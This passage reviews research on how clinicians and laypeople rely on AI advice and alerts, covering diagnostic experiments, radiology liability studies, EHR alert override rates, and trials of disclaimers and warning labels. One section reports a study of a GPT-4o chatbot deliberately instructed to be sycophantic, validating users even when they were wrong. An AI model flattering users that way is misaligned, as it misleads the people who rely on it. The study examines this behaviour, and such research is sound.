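Each combination of format and order had only about 19 physicians, so a 19-point difference is three or four people. Final accuracy did not differ significantly by order in either experiment. In *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, Columbia University's biomedical informatics department nonetheless says that clinicians who saw the AI first became "noticeably more likely to defer to it". The preprint's statistics are consistent with that effect but do not establish it, so they are weak support for requiring physicians to answer before seeing the AI's output.

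The definition of deference also fits the physicians' task poorly. On their own, they put the right disease first only 11.5% of the time. A physician who rejected the AI's wrong answer and gave a different wrong answer would still count as deferential if they also misdiagnosed every other image that came with a wrong AI answer. Because physicians' accuracy was already so low, the finding that wrong suggestions barely reduced it is weak evidence that they resisted bad advice.

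Medical students did the same task and were more often deferential than the physicians, which suggests that experience gives some protection.

The results for laypeople are clearer, since they were right 69.7% of the time without AI. The next table shows how two of the formats changed their accuracy.

| AI's answer | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare prediction | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | +4.8 points |
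| Written explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points | +7.7 points |

A written explanation thus had roughly the opposite effect to a uniform discount. It made people follow the AI more whether it was right or wrong, and they did better overall because it was right on 10 images in 12. At these rates, adding the explanation would help only if the AI were right more than about 58% of the time. Even poor explanations seemed convincing, since laypeople benefited from explanations that dermatologists had rated as low quality when the AI was right.

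The pattern may be different for physicians. MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reports that clinicians did best with a bare prediction. They improved 8.1 points more with it than with a written explanation, but this difference could be due to chance.

Xu and colleagues suggest that tools for the public could present their suggestions as preliminary information that a professional needs to confirm. They did not test this advisory label, which would be much like "unconfirmed" on an electrocardiogram. According to Columbia DBMI, Xu proposes a more informative approach, in which the AI sometimes tells the user not to rely heavily on a particular answer.

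### Results kept in the file or deleted

According to Dratsch in an article from the Radiological Society of North America, another way to reduce automation bias is to make users feel accountable for their own decisions. The effect could depend on what they expect to be held accountable for. A radiologist who worries about missing a cancer may check the AI's suggestion carefully, while one who worries about being on record as contradicting the AI may agree with it.

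Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, looked for this second effect. Six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions, at least a month apart, and decided each time whether the patient needed a follow-up CT scan. Half the X-rays came from patients with lung cancer. The radiologists believed they were evaluating several AI programs, but the researchers had chosen every AI result. The results were the same in all three AI sessions and wrong for 12 patients. They were "normal" for four patients with cancer and "abnormal" for eight without it.

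The first session had no AI. In one of the next two, the radiologists believed that the AI's results would stay in the patient's file, and in the other, they believed that nobody would save the results. The experimenter reinforced this by reading each result aloud. In the last session, the results again stayed in the file, and a box on the image marked the suspicious area whenever the AI's result was "abnormal".

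The findings come from five radiologists. The researchers excluded a sixth, who guessed that they were interested in his or her behavior and had not noticed whether results would be kept or deleted. The table gives the five readers' errors on the 12 X-rays with wrong AI results.

| Error | No AI | Kept, no box | Deleted, no box | Kept, with box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed cancers | 2.7% | 33.0% | 26.7% | 20.7% |
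| Unnecessary follow-up scans | 51.4% | 86.0% | 80.5% | 80.5% |

Wrong AI results increased the radiologists' errors far more than deleting those results reduced them. Without AI, the radiologists missed almost none of the four cancers, but they missed about a third when the AI labeled them normal and the result would stay in the file. Deleting the result instead reduced missed cancers by 6.3 percentage points, but this could be due to chance (p = 0.13). It also reduced unnecessary follow-up by 5.5 points, which was statistically significant (p = 0.03).

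Five radiologists judging eight X-rays make 40 decisions, so a fall of 5.5 points amounts to about two decisions. The difference in missed cancers is about one decision out of 20. All five worked at the same institution, and the paper lists all six participants among its authors. The experiment is good evidence that wrong AI results misled these readers, because that effect was large, but its findings on deletion are only a reason to investigate further.

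Deletion would also need to preserve radiologists' accuracy when the AI is right. The AI was right about the other 78 X-rays, and the radiologists read these more accurately in every AI session than without AI. The article's main text does not compare their accuracy on these X-rays when AI results were kept and when they were deleted. On the 12 X-rays with wrong results, deletion prevented about 0.7 errors per radiologist. If it had also lowered accuracy on the other 78 by one percentage point, the gain would have disappeared.

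The effect of the box is harder to explain. Missed cancers fell from 33.0% to 20.7% with the box (p = 0.04), but the AI drew no box on an X-ray it called normal, so the radiologists saw the same "normal" beside those four cancers as in the earlier sessions. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that boxes on other X-rays saved effort, leaving readers more attention for those without. The radiologists may also have improved with practice, because the session with the box always came last, when they were seeing the X-rays for the fourth time.

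The box had the same estimated effect on unnecessary follow-up as deletion, but the box's effect was not significant (p = 0.19). A box could plausibly help by showing a reader exactly what to check, much as a label might direct someone to the evidence. No session combined a box with deletion.

Nobody in the experiment could be sued or lose a patient, so Bernstein and colleagues think the effects may be larger in practice, where radiologists have more reason to fear a recorded disagreement with the AI. But a clinic that deleted AI results could not find out how often the AI was wrong or how often its radiologists noticed.

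### How liability can work against a label

An advisory label means that radiologists can overrule the AI, but if they do and are wrong, a jury may treat the AI's result as a warning they ignored. In Medicine@Brown (2025), Michael Bernstein, who also ran the keep-or-delete experiment, says that missing an abnormality the AI found could be legally worse for a radiologist than missing it without AI.

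His team tested how jurors might react by giving 1,334 US adults descriptions of two lawsuits, one over a missed brain bleed and one over a missed lung cancer. According to a summary by AZmed, a company that sells radiology AI, 72.9% of participants held the radiologist liable for missing the brain bleed when the AI had flagged it, compared with 50.0% when the AI had missed it too. For the cancer, the figures were 78.7% and 63.5%.

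Greater liability after an AI flag could lead a radiologist to order more follow-up scans. Suppose a radiologist orders a scan whenever the expected legal cost of a miss exceeds the cost of the scan, and that this threshold is normally a 10% chance of a bleed. If a flag raises the risk of liability after a miss from 50.0% to 72.9%, the threshold falls to 6.9%. This change comes from liability alone, before the radiologist considers whether the flag is evidence of a bleed, and an "advisory only" label does not remove it.

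The incentive also favors false alarms over misses. Both lawsuits concerned a missed abnormality, not harm from unnecessary tests after a false alarm. A radiologist who expects to be sued mainly over misses has reason to accept an AI's "abnormal" result even when it looks wrong.

Participants were more lenient toward the radiologist when they were told about the AI's errors. In one version of the brain bleed case, the share who held the radiologist liable for dismissing the AI's flag fell from 72.9% to 48.8% when participants learned that half of the AI's positive results were false alarms, according to AZmed. In another version, the AI had also missed the bleed. The share siding with the patient fell from half to one-third when participants learned how often the AI's negative results were wrong, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study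 finds* (2025).

These error rates worked as a kind of label for jurors. They could also affect radiologists, who might overrule a doubtful flag more readily if they expected a jury to hear how often such flags are wrong. None of the reported versions told jurors that the AI's output was advisory, so they do not show whether calling it that would protect a radiologist. Doing so might even hurt the radiologist's case by emphasizing that the decision was the radiologist's.

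Whether participants blamed the radiologist also depended on how the radiologist had reviewed the scan. Penn State describes a follow-up that used the same hypothetical case. In that case, according to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026), the radiologist missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged, and the patient then received a clot-dissolving drug that made the bleeding worse. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports that 75% of participants blamed a radiologist who had reviewed the scan only once, after the AI flagged it, compared with 53% when the radiologist had reviewed it twice.

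In both studies, people responded to short written cases, whereas real jurors hear evidence and deliberate together. The studies also measured jurors' opinions, which radiologists may not know or care about when they read a scan. Still, the follow-up suggests that jurors give radiologists some credit for visible checking, even when they reach the same wrong answer. In an interview with AJMC (2026), Bernstein acknowledges that a second reading takes more time and says each practice must weigh that against the lower legal risk.

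## Alerts called advisories in electronic health records

Clinicians dismiss most of the alerts they see in electronic health records, including some that are correct, whereas the image readers often accepted bad advice.

An electronic health record is the software in which clinicians read a patient's history and enter orders. When a doctor orders a drug, the software checks it against the patient's other drugs and recorded allergies. If it finds a conflict, it displays an alert before the order goes through. Other alerts appear when someone opens a patient's chart, for instance to suggest an overdue test or warn that a predictive model rates the patient as high-risk. Epic, a large vendor of this software, has called such messages BestPractice Advisories. The name fits because the clinician can usually close the window and carry on.

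### Passive notices, soft stops and hard stops

HealthITAnalytics, reporting on a review by a team at Yale, describes three levels of alert. A passive alert, such as an icon or a line of text, can be ignored without clicking on anything. A soft stop interrupts the clinician with a window that requires a response, often a reason for going ahead. A hard stop prevents the action altogether, or allows it only if a third party overrides the alert.

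Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening*, tested how much clinicians' response to an alert depends on whether it interrupts them. At neurology clinics in Vanderbilt University Medical Center, a statistical model estimated each patient's risk of attempting suicide within 30 days and flagged 596 visits where the risk was at least 2%. In about half of these visits, chosen at random, an alert window opened automatically. In the others, the words "elevated suicide risk score" appeared in a side panel, and clinicians could open the same window by hovering over them. Clinicians chose to assess the patient's suicide risk in 42% of visits with the interruption and 4% of those without it.

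Clinicians chose to do an assessment in 121 of the interrupted visits, but their notes recorded one in only 63, or 22% of all interrupted visits, so some clinicians may not have followed through. That rate was still well above the 4% for the passive notice and the 8% that the same clinics had recorded for similar patients a year earlier. No patient in either group had a documented suicide attempt or episode of suicidal thoughts in the next 30 days, so the trial cannot show whether the extra assessments protected anyone.

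### How often clinicians override alerts

O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025) pooled studies of drug-interaction alerts and estimated that clinicians override 79.8% of them (*Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*). Rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%. Other sets of alerts can have even higher rates. In Canadian hospital records from 2023, clinicians overrode 98% of 850,672 medication alerts, according to *Characterization and validation of electronic medical record data for pharmacoepidemiologic research*. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* reports that clinicians overrode 98.9% of 101,492 drug-allergy alerts in the same year. There were about 11 of these alerts for each patient who had any.

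Clinicians override some rarer alerts much less often. In *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice*, clinicians overrode 37% of 2,361 alerts about patients whose genes affect how they process certain painkillers. The rate changed little from year to year between 2020 and 2024, but it was 14% in inpatient care and 52% in family and internal medicine. *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts* reports that MedGuard, an alert system at a hospital in Taiwan, flagged only 2.28% of outpatient prescriptions in 2023, and that physicians accepted its advice on 57% of those.

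A common explanation for high override rates is alert fatigue, in which people pay less attention to alerts after seeing many that needed no action. Fatigue could explain why MedGuard's acceptance rate fell from 72% to 51% during the year and then held steady, but the physicians might also have learned which of its suggestions were unhelpful.

Researchers rarely measure fatigue in a way that would separate these explanations. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one that defined a measure of fatigue, the number of alerts. They propose looking for a sustained fall in the share of appropriate responses, after accounting for other causes. The MedGuard figures show a fall in acceptance, but not whether the responses became less appropriate.

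Ray and colleagues also argue that fatigue is a more likely explanation when override rates are similar for every type of alert. The drug-allergy figures fit this pattern, since clinicians overrode 98.5% of alerts about life-threatening reactions and 98.9% of the rest. But the rates would also be similar if almost all the alerts were unnecessary. More than half concerned opioids, and among the most frequent reactions listed were itching and nausea, which opioids commonly cause in people who are not allergic to them.

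### Justified overrides and missed warnings

A high override rate alone does not show under-reliance, because the clinician may be right to reject the alert. *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients* reports that only one in 11 interaction alerts called for medical action before the patient's next regular visit. The others were irrelevant to the patient or concerned a problem the doctor was already managing.

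If that proportion held elsewhere, clinicians who acted on exactly the alerts that warranted action would override 91% of all alerts. Clinicians who acted on the same number of alerts but always chose the wrong ones would also override 91%, and they would miss every warning that mattered. In the primary care study, the doctors did not act in the one case in 11 where they should have.

Some clinicians override an alert because they intend to check the finding first, which is what an advisory label is meant to encourage. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* examined an alert about high blood pressure in patients with chronic kidney disease, which clinicians overrode 742 times out of 1,243. In 650 of those overrides (88%), the reason they chose was that they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or discuss the matter with the patient. These are sensible ways to check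 an uncertain finding, if the clinicians followed through. A hospital that counted only overrides would treat all 742 as rejections.

Clinicians may also know something the rule does not account for. In the study of painkillers, they accepted 40% of alerts when the patient had taken that type of drug before and 96% (calculated from the published counts) when the patient had not. Past use without trouble is relevant evidence, though it does not rule out later harm. Other alerts are faulty. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* gives the example of a prompt about hospital admission that appears by accident when an outpatient clinician opens the patient's record.

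Someone has to judge each override to find the missed warnings. Studies that did this for drug interactions found that between 3.2% and more than 90% of overrides were inappropriate, according to O'Sullivan and colleagues. The range is probably this wide because the studies differed in the alerts, the standards for judging overrides, and how carefully clinicians read the alerts. The reasons clinicians enter help only a little, because a doctor could enter a common one, such as "will monitor", either with a plan to monitor the patient or just to close the window.

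### Sorting alerts by severity

One response to these problems is to label alerts by severity so that the important ones stand out. *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared two academic medical centers that used the same service to check for drug interactions. One displayed alerts differently according to severity, with hard stops for the most severe, and the other did not. The researchers analyzed 71,350 alerts from a year of inpatient prescribing that began in February 2004.

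| Alerts accepted | Tiered hospital | Untiered hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Most severe | 100% | 34% |
| Moderately severe | 29% | 10% |
| All | 29% | 10% |

The 100% figure does not measure the label's effect, because a hard stop leaves the clinician no way to reject the alert. The hospitals differed both in how they presented severe alerts and in what they required clinicians to do about them, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of the two.

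The moderately severe alerts are more informative, since the hard stops were for the most severe ones. Clinicians at the tiered hospital accepted almost three times as many of these moderate alerts. *Tiered Inpatient DDI Acceptance Rates*, a slide on the same comparison, attributes this to less alert fatigue, because fewer alerts interrupted people at the tiered hospital. If that is right, much of the benefit came from removing interruptions rather than labeling the remaining alerts. The hospitals were not randomly assigned to their systems, so they may also have differed in other ways.

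At the hospital that did not tier its alerts by severity, clinicians were still more than three times as likely to accept a severe alert as a moderate one, presumably because they recognized dangerous combinations from the drug names. A severity label adds less when readers can already judge the severity themselves.

*Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (2026), a more recent study, reports on a specialty hospital whose software issued alerts at three levels. The interception rate was 96.9% for "mandatory" alerts, 54.2% for "warnings" and 0.99% for "reminders". Reminders, the closest to an advisory label, made up 42% of all alerts. As with the earlier study, the labels alone may not explain the difference, because each level covered different kinds of prescribing problem and, judging by their names, the levels also differed in what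 the doctor had to do.

Severity made much less difference in another study of electronic prescribing, where clinicians accepted the most serious alerts only a little more often than the rest. Patient Safety Solutions' *Patient Safety Tip of the Week* contrasts this study with the one by Paterno and colleagues. To measure the label's effect, a hospital could randomly assign prescribers to see severity labels or not, and separately assign them to face a hard stop or not.

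A study would also need to follow the patients, who are not necessarily safer when clinicians accept more alerts. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* (Holbrook, Silva and colleagues, 2025) reviewed eight studies with 43,413 patients that compared care with and without interaction alerts. The alerts roughly doubled the odds of the intended change in prescribing. They did not significantly reduce the harmful interactions they targeted, although the confidence interval for the odds ratio (0.56 to 1.34) is consistent with either a sizable benefit or some harm.

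### A nearly hard stop

A hospital can make advice compulsory if clinicians ignore it. In a randomized trial published in 2010, Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania tried this with the anticoagulant warfarin and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, which greatly increase the risk of bleeding when taken together. Strom called this "one of the very, very few drug interactions that have been shown to matter", according to Penn Medicine.

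The researchers randomly assigned nearly 2,000 clinicians to the hospitals' existing procedure, which involved a pharmacist, or to a "nearly hard stop", which blocked the order unless the clinician certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed both drugs. Clinicians responded as desired, by not reordering the drug within 10 minutes of the alert, after 57.2% of alerts in the nearly-hard-stop group and 13.5% in the other group.

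The university's ethics board ended the trial after about six months because four patients in the nearly-hard-stop group had delays in getting drugs they needed, two for warfarin and two for the antibiotic. Penn Medicine reports that none came to harm. The board had at first rejected the trial because the new alert seemed so certain to work that denying it to the control group looked unethical.

The trial's main measure could not have revealed this problem, because it counted a doctor who gave up on an order the patient needed as a success, just like one who avoided a dangerous combination. The 10-minute limit may also have made the existing procedure look worse than it was, if pharmacists took longer than that to intervene.

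Four delays among 194 alerts is a rate of about 2%. The trial did not establish how many serious bleeds the alert would have prevented, so it can't show whether the delays were justified. It does show that a compulsory alert can delay treatment even when experts agree the interaction is dangerous. Strom estimated that about 300 patients a year at the two hospitals still received both drugs, sometimes for good reason, as with certain HIV patients.

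Hospital protocol can have a similar effect without any change to the software. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* (2026) describes a case involving Adam Hart, a Nevada nurse who was helping in an emergency department. An AI system flagged an elderly woman for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, and the protocol called for intravenous fluids. Hart saw that she had a dialysis catheter and warned that her kidneys could not handle the fluid, but the charge nurse told him to go ahead because of the alert. He refused, and a doctor ordered a drug to raise her blood pressure instead. The hospital said that AI "supports, not supersedes" its staff's judgment, but Hart could follow his own judgment only by refusing the charge nurse's instruction.

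### After an AI warning of sepsis or deterioration

One passive notice appears to have saved lives, although Walsh and colleagues' trial might suggest that such notices are useless. *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2024) tested a model that predicts which hospital patients will deteriorate. The model estimates how worried nurses are from their patterns of checking on patients and recording what they find. A green, yellow or red icon on the patient list shows the result, and the software updates it hourly without interrupting anyone.

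The researchers randomly assigned 74 hospital units to have the icon or not, and analyzed 60,893 stays. Mortality was 0.55% with the icon and 0.95% without it, according to NEJM Journal Watch. After adjustment, the risk of death was 35.6% lower in units with the icon, and the risk of an unplanned transfer to intensive care was 24.9% higher. The extra transfers suggest that staff acted on the warnings, even though the hospitals had not changed their rules on when to escalate care.

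This notice worked better than the one about suicide risk, possibly because every nurse and prescriber on the team could see it on a screen they used constantly, and because it concerned a danger that hospital staff already watch for. The colors showed which patients were most at risk, which may also have helped. The comparison units had no icon, so the trial cannot show whether grading the risk helped more than a plain warning would have.

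Trials of sepsis alerts usually measure how soon patients get treatment. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (2026), a systematic review, describes a randomized trial in a Thai hospital where a machine-learning alert raised the share of sepsis patients who received antibiotics within an hour from 60.1% to 68.4%. In another randomized trial, a warning flag cut the median time to antibiotics from 3.0 to 2.3 hours, but the system also automatically notified a pharmacist, who may have contributed as much to the faster treatment as the flag did.

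*Do Customized Electronic Health Records-Based Sepsis Alerts Help Clinicians Treat Suspected Sepsis*, a conference poster on 7,084 emergency patients, reports that a customized alert did not shorten the time to ordering antibiotics. For 22% of the patients, the alert appeared after a clinician had already ordered them, so dismissing it would not indicate under-reliance or alert fatigue.

Studies that compare quick and slow responses to alerts are harder to interpret. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* describes a study of 6,877 sepsis patients at five hospitals, in which mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians confirmed the alert within three hours. But the clinicians decided when to respond, and they may have been quicker with patients whose sepsis was easier to recognize or treat. If so, some of those patients would have done better even without an alert.

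## Warnings that an AI may be wrong, tested in controlled experiments

In hospital records, a severity label often came with a change in how hard the alert was to dismiss, so the effect of the wording alone is difficult to determine. Experimenters can isolate that effect by giving everyone the same machine advice and varying only the warning.

### A warning before an easy task

Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, ran three experiments in which people played clinicians diagnosing an invented disease. Each image showed a tissue sample with dark and light cells, in splits ranging from 80/20 to 60/40, and the majority color determined the diagnosis. Participants had to pass a practice round, so they could all apply the rule without help.

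A simulated AI then showed its answer above each of 60 samples. It was wrong on 10, all of the same kind, for example those with 40% dark cells and 60% light ones. None of the errors came in the first ten samples, because an early mistake might have made participants trust the AI less. Afterward, participants classified 25 more samples without the AI, which tested whether they would keep making its mistake. Vicente and Matute call this inheriting the AI's bias.

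The 175 university students in Experiment 1 formed three groups. One read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another that 80% were correct, and the third read nothing about accuracy. In Experiment 2, 198 people recruited online read that AI recommendations "can help to reduce human error", and about half then read a general warning that such systems are not infallible and can be biased or mistaken. Experiment 3 repeated this with 243 people, about a third of whom read the warning but had no help from the AI.

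The table shows how often people misclassified the kind of sample that the AI got wrong. The figures for Experiment 2 are averages across two versions of the task.

| Experiment | What participants read | With the AI | After the AI was gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 1 | "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | Nothing about accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| 2 | General warning | 17% | 14% |
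| 2 | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| 3 | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | General warning, but no AI at any point | 4% | 6% |

Vicente and Matute conclude from Experiment 1 that stressing the AI's errors works better than stressing its accuracy. The averages are consistent with this, but the groups given the two messages did not differ significantly. The "20% wrong" group did better than the uninformed group, but only in the second half of the AI-assisted phase (p = 0.022). A separate analysis that controlled for which color meant disease found no significant difference among the three groups over the whole AI-assisted phase (p = 0.068). So there is some evidence that telling people the error rate makes them more careful, but very little that one phrasing works better than the other.

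Experiment 2 is better evidence for warnings. The general warning cut errors from 30% to 17%, and the overall difference between the groups was clear (p = 0.005). The warning did not seem to increase errors on the equally close samples where the AI was right, since both groups got about 6% of those wrong. However, the unwarned group had read only a sentence praising AI, so the warning may have worked partly by offsetting that praise.

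The same warning had much less effect in Experiment 3, where warned and unwarned participants accepted the AI's wrong answers about equally often. Both groups did far worse on the samples the AI got wrong than people without the AI, who misclassified only 4% of them. The AI was right on five in six samples, but the published rates imply that even with the warning, using it roughly doubled people's errors across all 60 samples, from about 3% to about 6%.

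Vicente and Matute argue that the warning still protected people after the AI was gone. At that point, the warned group did not differ significantly from people who had never had the AI, while the unwarned group did. But testing the warning requires comparing the warned and unwarned groups with each other, and that difference was not significant. The averages of 15% and 24% are consistent with Experiment 2 but add little to its evidence.

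The participants' estimates may explain why the warning had so little effect. In Experiment 3, 81% of the unwarned participants said they had noticed errors, compared with 85% of the warned ones, and both groups put the AI's error rate at about 20%, close to the true 16.7%. In Experiment 1, the uninformed group made the most accurate estimate but also the most errors. These participants already knew roughly what was in the warning, and they still followed the AI on many of the samples it got wrong.

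### A disclaimer, highlighted words and a withheld answer

AI advice had little room to help in Vicente and Matute's task, so the results could hardly show whether a warning made people reject good advice. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, used harder questions and had participants answer both before and after seeing the advice. Their 400 participants each answered two logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. The advice came from the language model GPT-4o, and the researchers arranged for it to be bad about as often as good.

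One group saw the plain advice. A second group saw answers that each ended with a disclaimer beginning "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem". A third saw words with high model uncertainty highlighted in red or pink. A fourth saw the reasoning without the answer and had to work out what it implied.

The next table gives the results for the logic questions, counting only cases where the participant and the AI disagreed at first. The second column is 100% minus the published rate of correct self-reliance.

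| Form of advice | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% |
| With disclaimer | 71% | 44% |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% |
| Answer withheld | 58% | 37% |

Highlighting and withholding the answer both significantly reduced over-reliance. People also seemed to accept right advice less often, though those drops could be due to chance. Taken at face value, highlighting lowered acceptance of right advice by 14 points and of wrong advice by 18. With those figures, highlighting would improve accuracy overall only if the AI were right in fewer than about 56% of its disagreements with people. For withholding the answer, the limit is about 70%. The real limits are lower, because each question had five options and someone who rejects a wrong answer may be keeping a different wrong answer.

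Only the disclaimer raised acceptance of right advice while lowering acceptance of wrong advice. The ratio between the two rates rose from 1.17 to 1.62 (p = 0.04). This is encouraging for such a simple measure, but the result is based on two questions. It was also the only significant result among 12 comparisons, because Bo and colleagues tested the same ratio for the other two interventions, and for all three on the estimates, using three definitions of reliance. None of the interventions significantly changed how many logic questions people finally got right.

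In the jar estimation task, no intervention significantly improved people's ability to tell good advice from bad. Withholding the answer, so that participants had to do the last step of the calculation themselves, reduced their use of good and bad advice by similar amounts. Participants given plain advice moved at least slightly toward it 91% of the time when it was better than their own estimate and 85% of the time when it was not. When the answer was withheld, those figures fell to 67% and 57%. The disclaimer made people move less far toward the advice on average, but it didn't make them clearly better at choosing when to move either.

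The highlighting may have failed because it was based on word probabilities. Words appeared in red if the model had given them a probability below about 37% as it wrote, and in pink if the probability was between about 37% and 61%. A model can give a word a low probability merely because several synonyms would do as well, so a red word may not be part of a doubtful claim. Participants learned only that the colors meant "uncertain" and "slightly uncertain". They rated the highlighted advice as less accurate and less helpful than the plain version, and they took longer to deal with it.

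Participants' confidence was also a poor guide to their mistakes. On the logic questions, it rose more after they wrongly followed or rejected the AI's advice than after they made the right choice. The disclaimer did better on this measure too, since people who saw it gained less confidence from following wrong advice than right advice.

### Lower trust with little change in influence

A warning can also change what people think of an AI without much changing its influence on them. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, using a chatbot built to be sycophantic, one that flatters users and agrees with them even when they are wrong. The 2,610 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat their behavior as reasonable and justified.

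Three of the four groups had a banner above the chat throughout. The mildest said only that the chatbot was AI, not human. A stronger one said that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". The strongest added that this had been shown to harm people's relationships and well-being.

The mildest banner had no detectable effect on any measured outcome. The other two slightly lowered participants' trust in the chatbot, how objective they thought it was, and their wish to use it again, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. Neither significantly changed how strongly participants believed they were in the right, or how willing they were to apologize or make amends.

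The gap between perception and influence is less clear than the paper's title suggests. With the strongest banner, participants' belief that they were in the right fell by 0.09 standard deviations and the chatbot's perceived objectivity fell by 0.11, though only the drop in objectivity was statistically significant. The confidence interval for the drop in belief extends to 0.20, beyond the 0.15 reduction that the researchers had decided in advance would matter. The evidence on making amends is firmer, because the strongest banner's estimated effect was almost exactly zero and the confidence interval rules out an improvement of more than 0.09.

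Every chatbot in the experiment was sycophantic, so the experiment cannot show how much influence the flattery had, or how much of it a warning could have removed. Some participants may also have been right, and a banner that made them doubt themselves would still have counted as a success. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery works partly by making people feel understood and cared for, and neither of the stronger banners reduced that feeling.

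*Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) reports a similar result from an experiment with 500 people on using chatbots for health information. Telling participants about the risks lowered their trust in chatbots, especially when the risks concerned health, but did not make them more confident about when to rely on one. Participants who knew less about AI tended to lose more trust, without a matching gain in confidence about their decisions.

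ChatGPT's own warning that it can make mistakes had no measurable effect on how often medical students changed their diagnoses. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, gave 186 students three cases that each fitted two diagnoses. After choosing one, students read an explanation, attributed to ChatGPT, that argued for the other. They changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the warning and 15.3% without it.

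The students were already ignoring most of the advice, and Kıyak and colleagues think ChatGPT had too little credibility left for a warning to reduce. The trial could still have missed a sizable effect, since the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.46 to 2.59. It also could not show whether the students were right to resist, because the cases were deliberately ambiguous. The warning may have prompted some thought. Of the students who kept their diagnosis, 60% of the warned group explained why they disagreed with the AI, compared with 51% of the others (p = 0.059).

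### Labels that name AI as the source

Lawmakers have shown more interest in labels that identify a text's source than in warnings about errors. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) had 1,601 Americans read an AI-written argument for one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student-athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest nothing about the author.

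In Gallegos and colleagues' 2025 preprint, the arguments raised support for the policies by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Although 92.0% of the people who saw a label believed it, the labels did not significantly change how persuaded people were, how accurate they thought the message was or whether they meant to share it. The estimated difference in support between the AI label and no label was 0.11 points (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96), so the AI label is unlikely to have removed even a fifth of the arguments' effect. Older people, however, were less persuaded by the text when it carried the AI label than when it carried the human one.

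This is good evidence against using source labels to make messages less persuasive, but weak evidence about over-reliance. The researchers had corrected the factual errors in the messages, so a reader who found them convincing was not making a mistake. The quality of an argument for paying student-athletes also doesn't depend on whether a machine wrote it. In addition, the label described the AI as an expert, much as the physicians who read chest X-rays learned that CHEST-AI was on par with specialists.

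The source matters more for a photograph because its value as evidence depends on a camera having been there. *Labeling AI-generated media online* reports two experiments in which labels on AI-generated images reduced belief in the images' implied claims by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. However, *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) reports that users appear to treat an AI label as a judgment on whether the accompanying claim is true. A label on an AI-made illustration could therefore make readers doubt a true story.

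### When the warning is wrong

A warning on a particular item acts as a second piece of advice, and people can over-rely on that too. In *People adhere to content warning labels even when they are wrong*, Horne and Nevo (2025) ran three experiments with 1,313 people in which some news headlines carried mistaken warnings. Participants still relied on the warnings when deciding which news to trust. Horne and Nevo see this as a sensible habit misapplied. Until now, people have written most warning labels for news and have mostly got them right, so readers have had good reason to follow them.

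Accurate warnings of this kind are among the most effective labels researchers have tested. According to The Psychologist, warning labels cut belief in false headlines by nearly 30%, and by 12.9% even among people with no trust in fact-checkers. Because people are willing to believe labels, mistaken ones are harmful.

Suppose an AI gives 100 answers, 10 of them wrong, and a second program puts warnings on 8 of the wrong answers and one in ten of the right ones. It will mark 17 answers, 9 of which are right. A reader who rejects every marked answer avoids 8 errors but loses 9 right answers. When errors are rarer, an even larger share of the warnings falls on right answers, which supports Horne and Nevo's advice to think carefully about what needs a label instead of trying to label everything false.

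### Does it depend on how easily the reader can check?

A warning prompts people to look again, so it may help when checking is easy and do little otherwise. Several of these results fit that explanation. In Vicente and Matute's Experiment 2, participants could check the AI by comparing two colors, and the warning worked. In Bo and colleagues' study, nobody could count the hidden chickpeas in the jars, and the disclaimer brought no clear improvement. Checking was also hard for the medical students, whose cases had no clear answer, and for people telling a chatbot about a quarrel, who had only their own side of it to check against.

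Experiment 3 used the same easy task and the same wording as Experiment 2, but warned participants still got a third of the critical samples wrong, and the warning's effect was too small to detect. Chance may explain some of the difference between the two experiments. Their combined error rate, weighted by group size, was about 24% with the warning and 32% without it. The warning therefore had a modest benefit at best, under nearly ideal conditions for checking.

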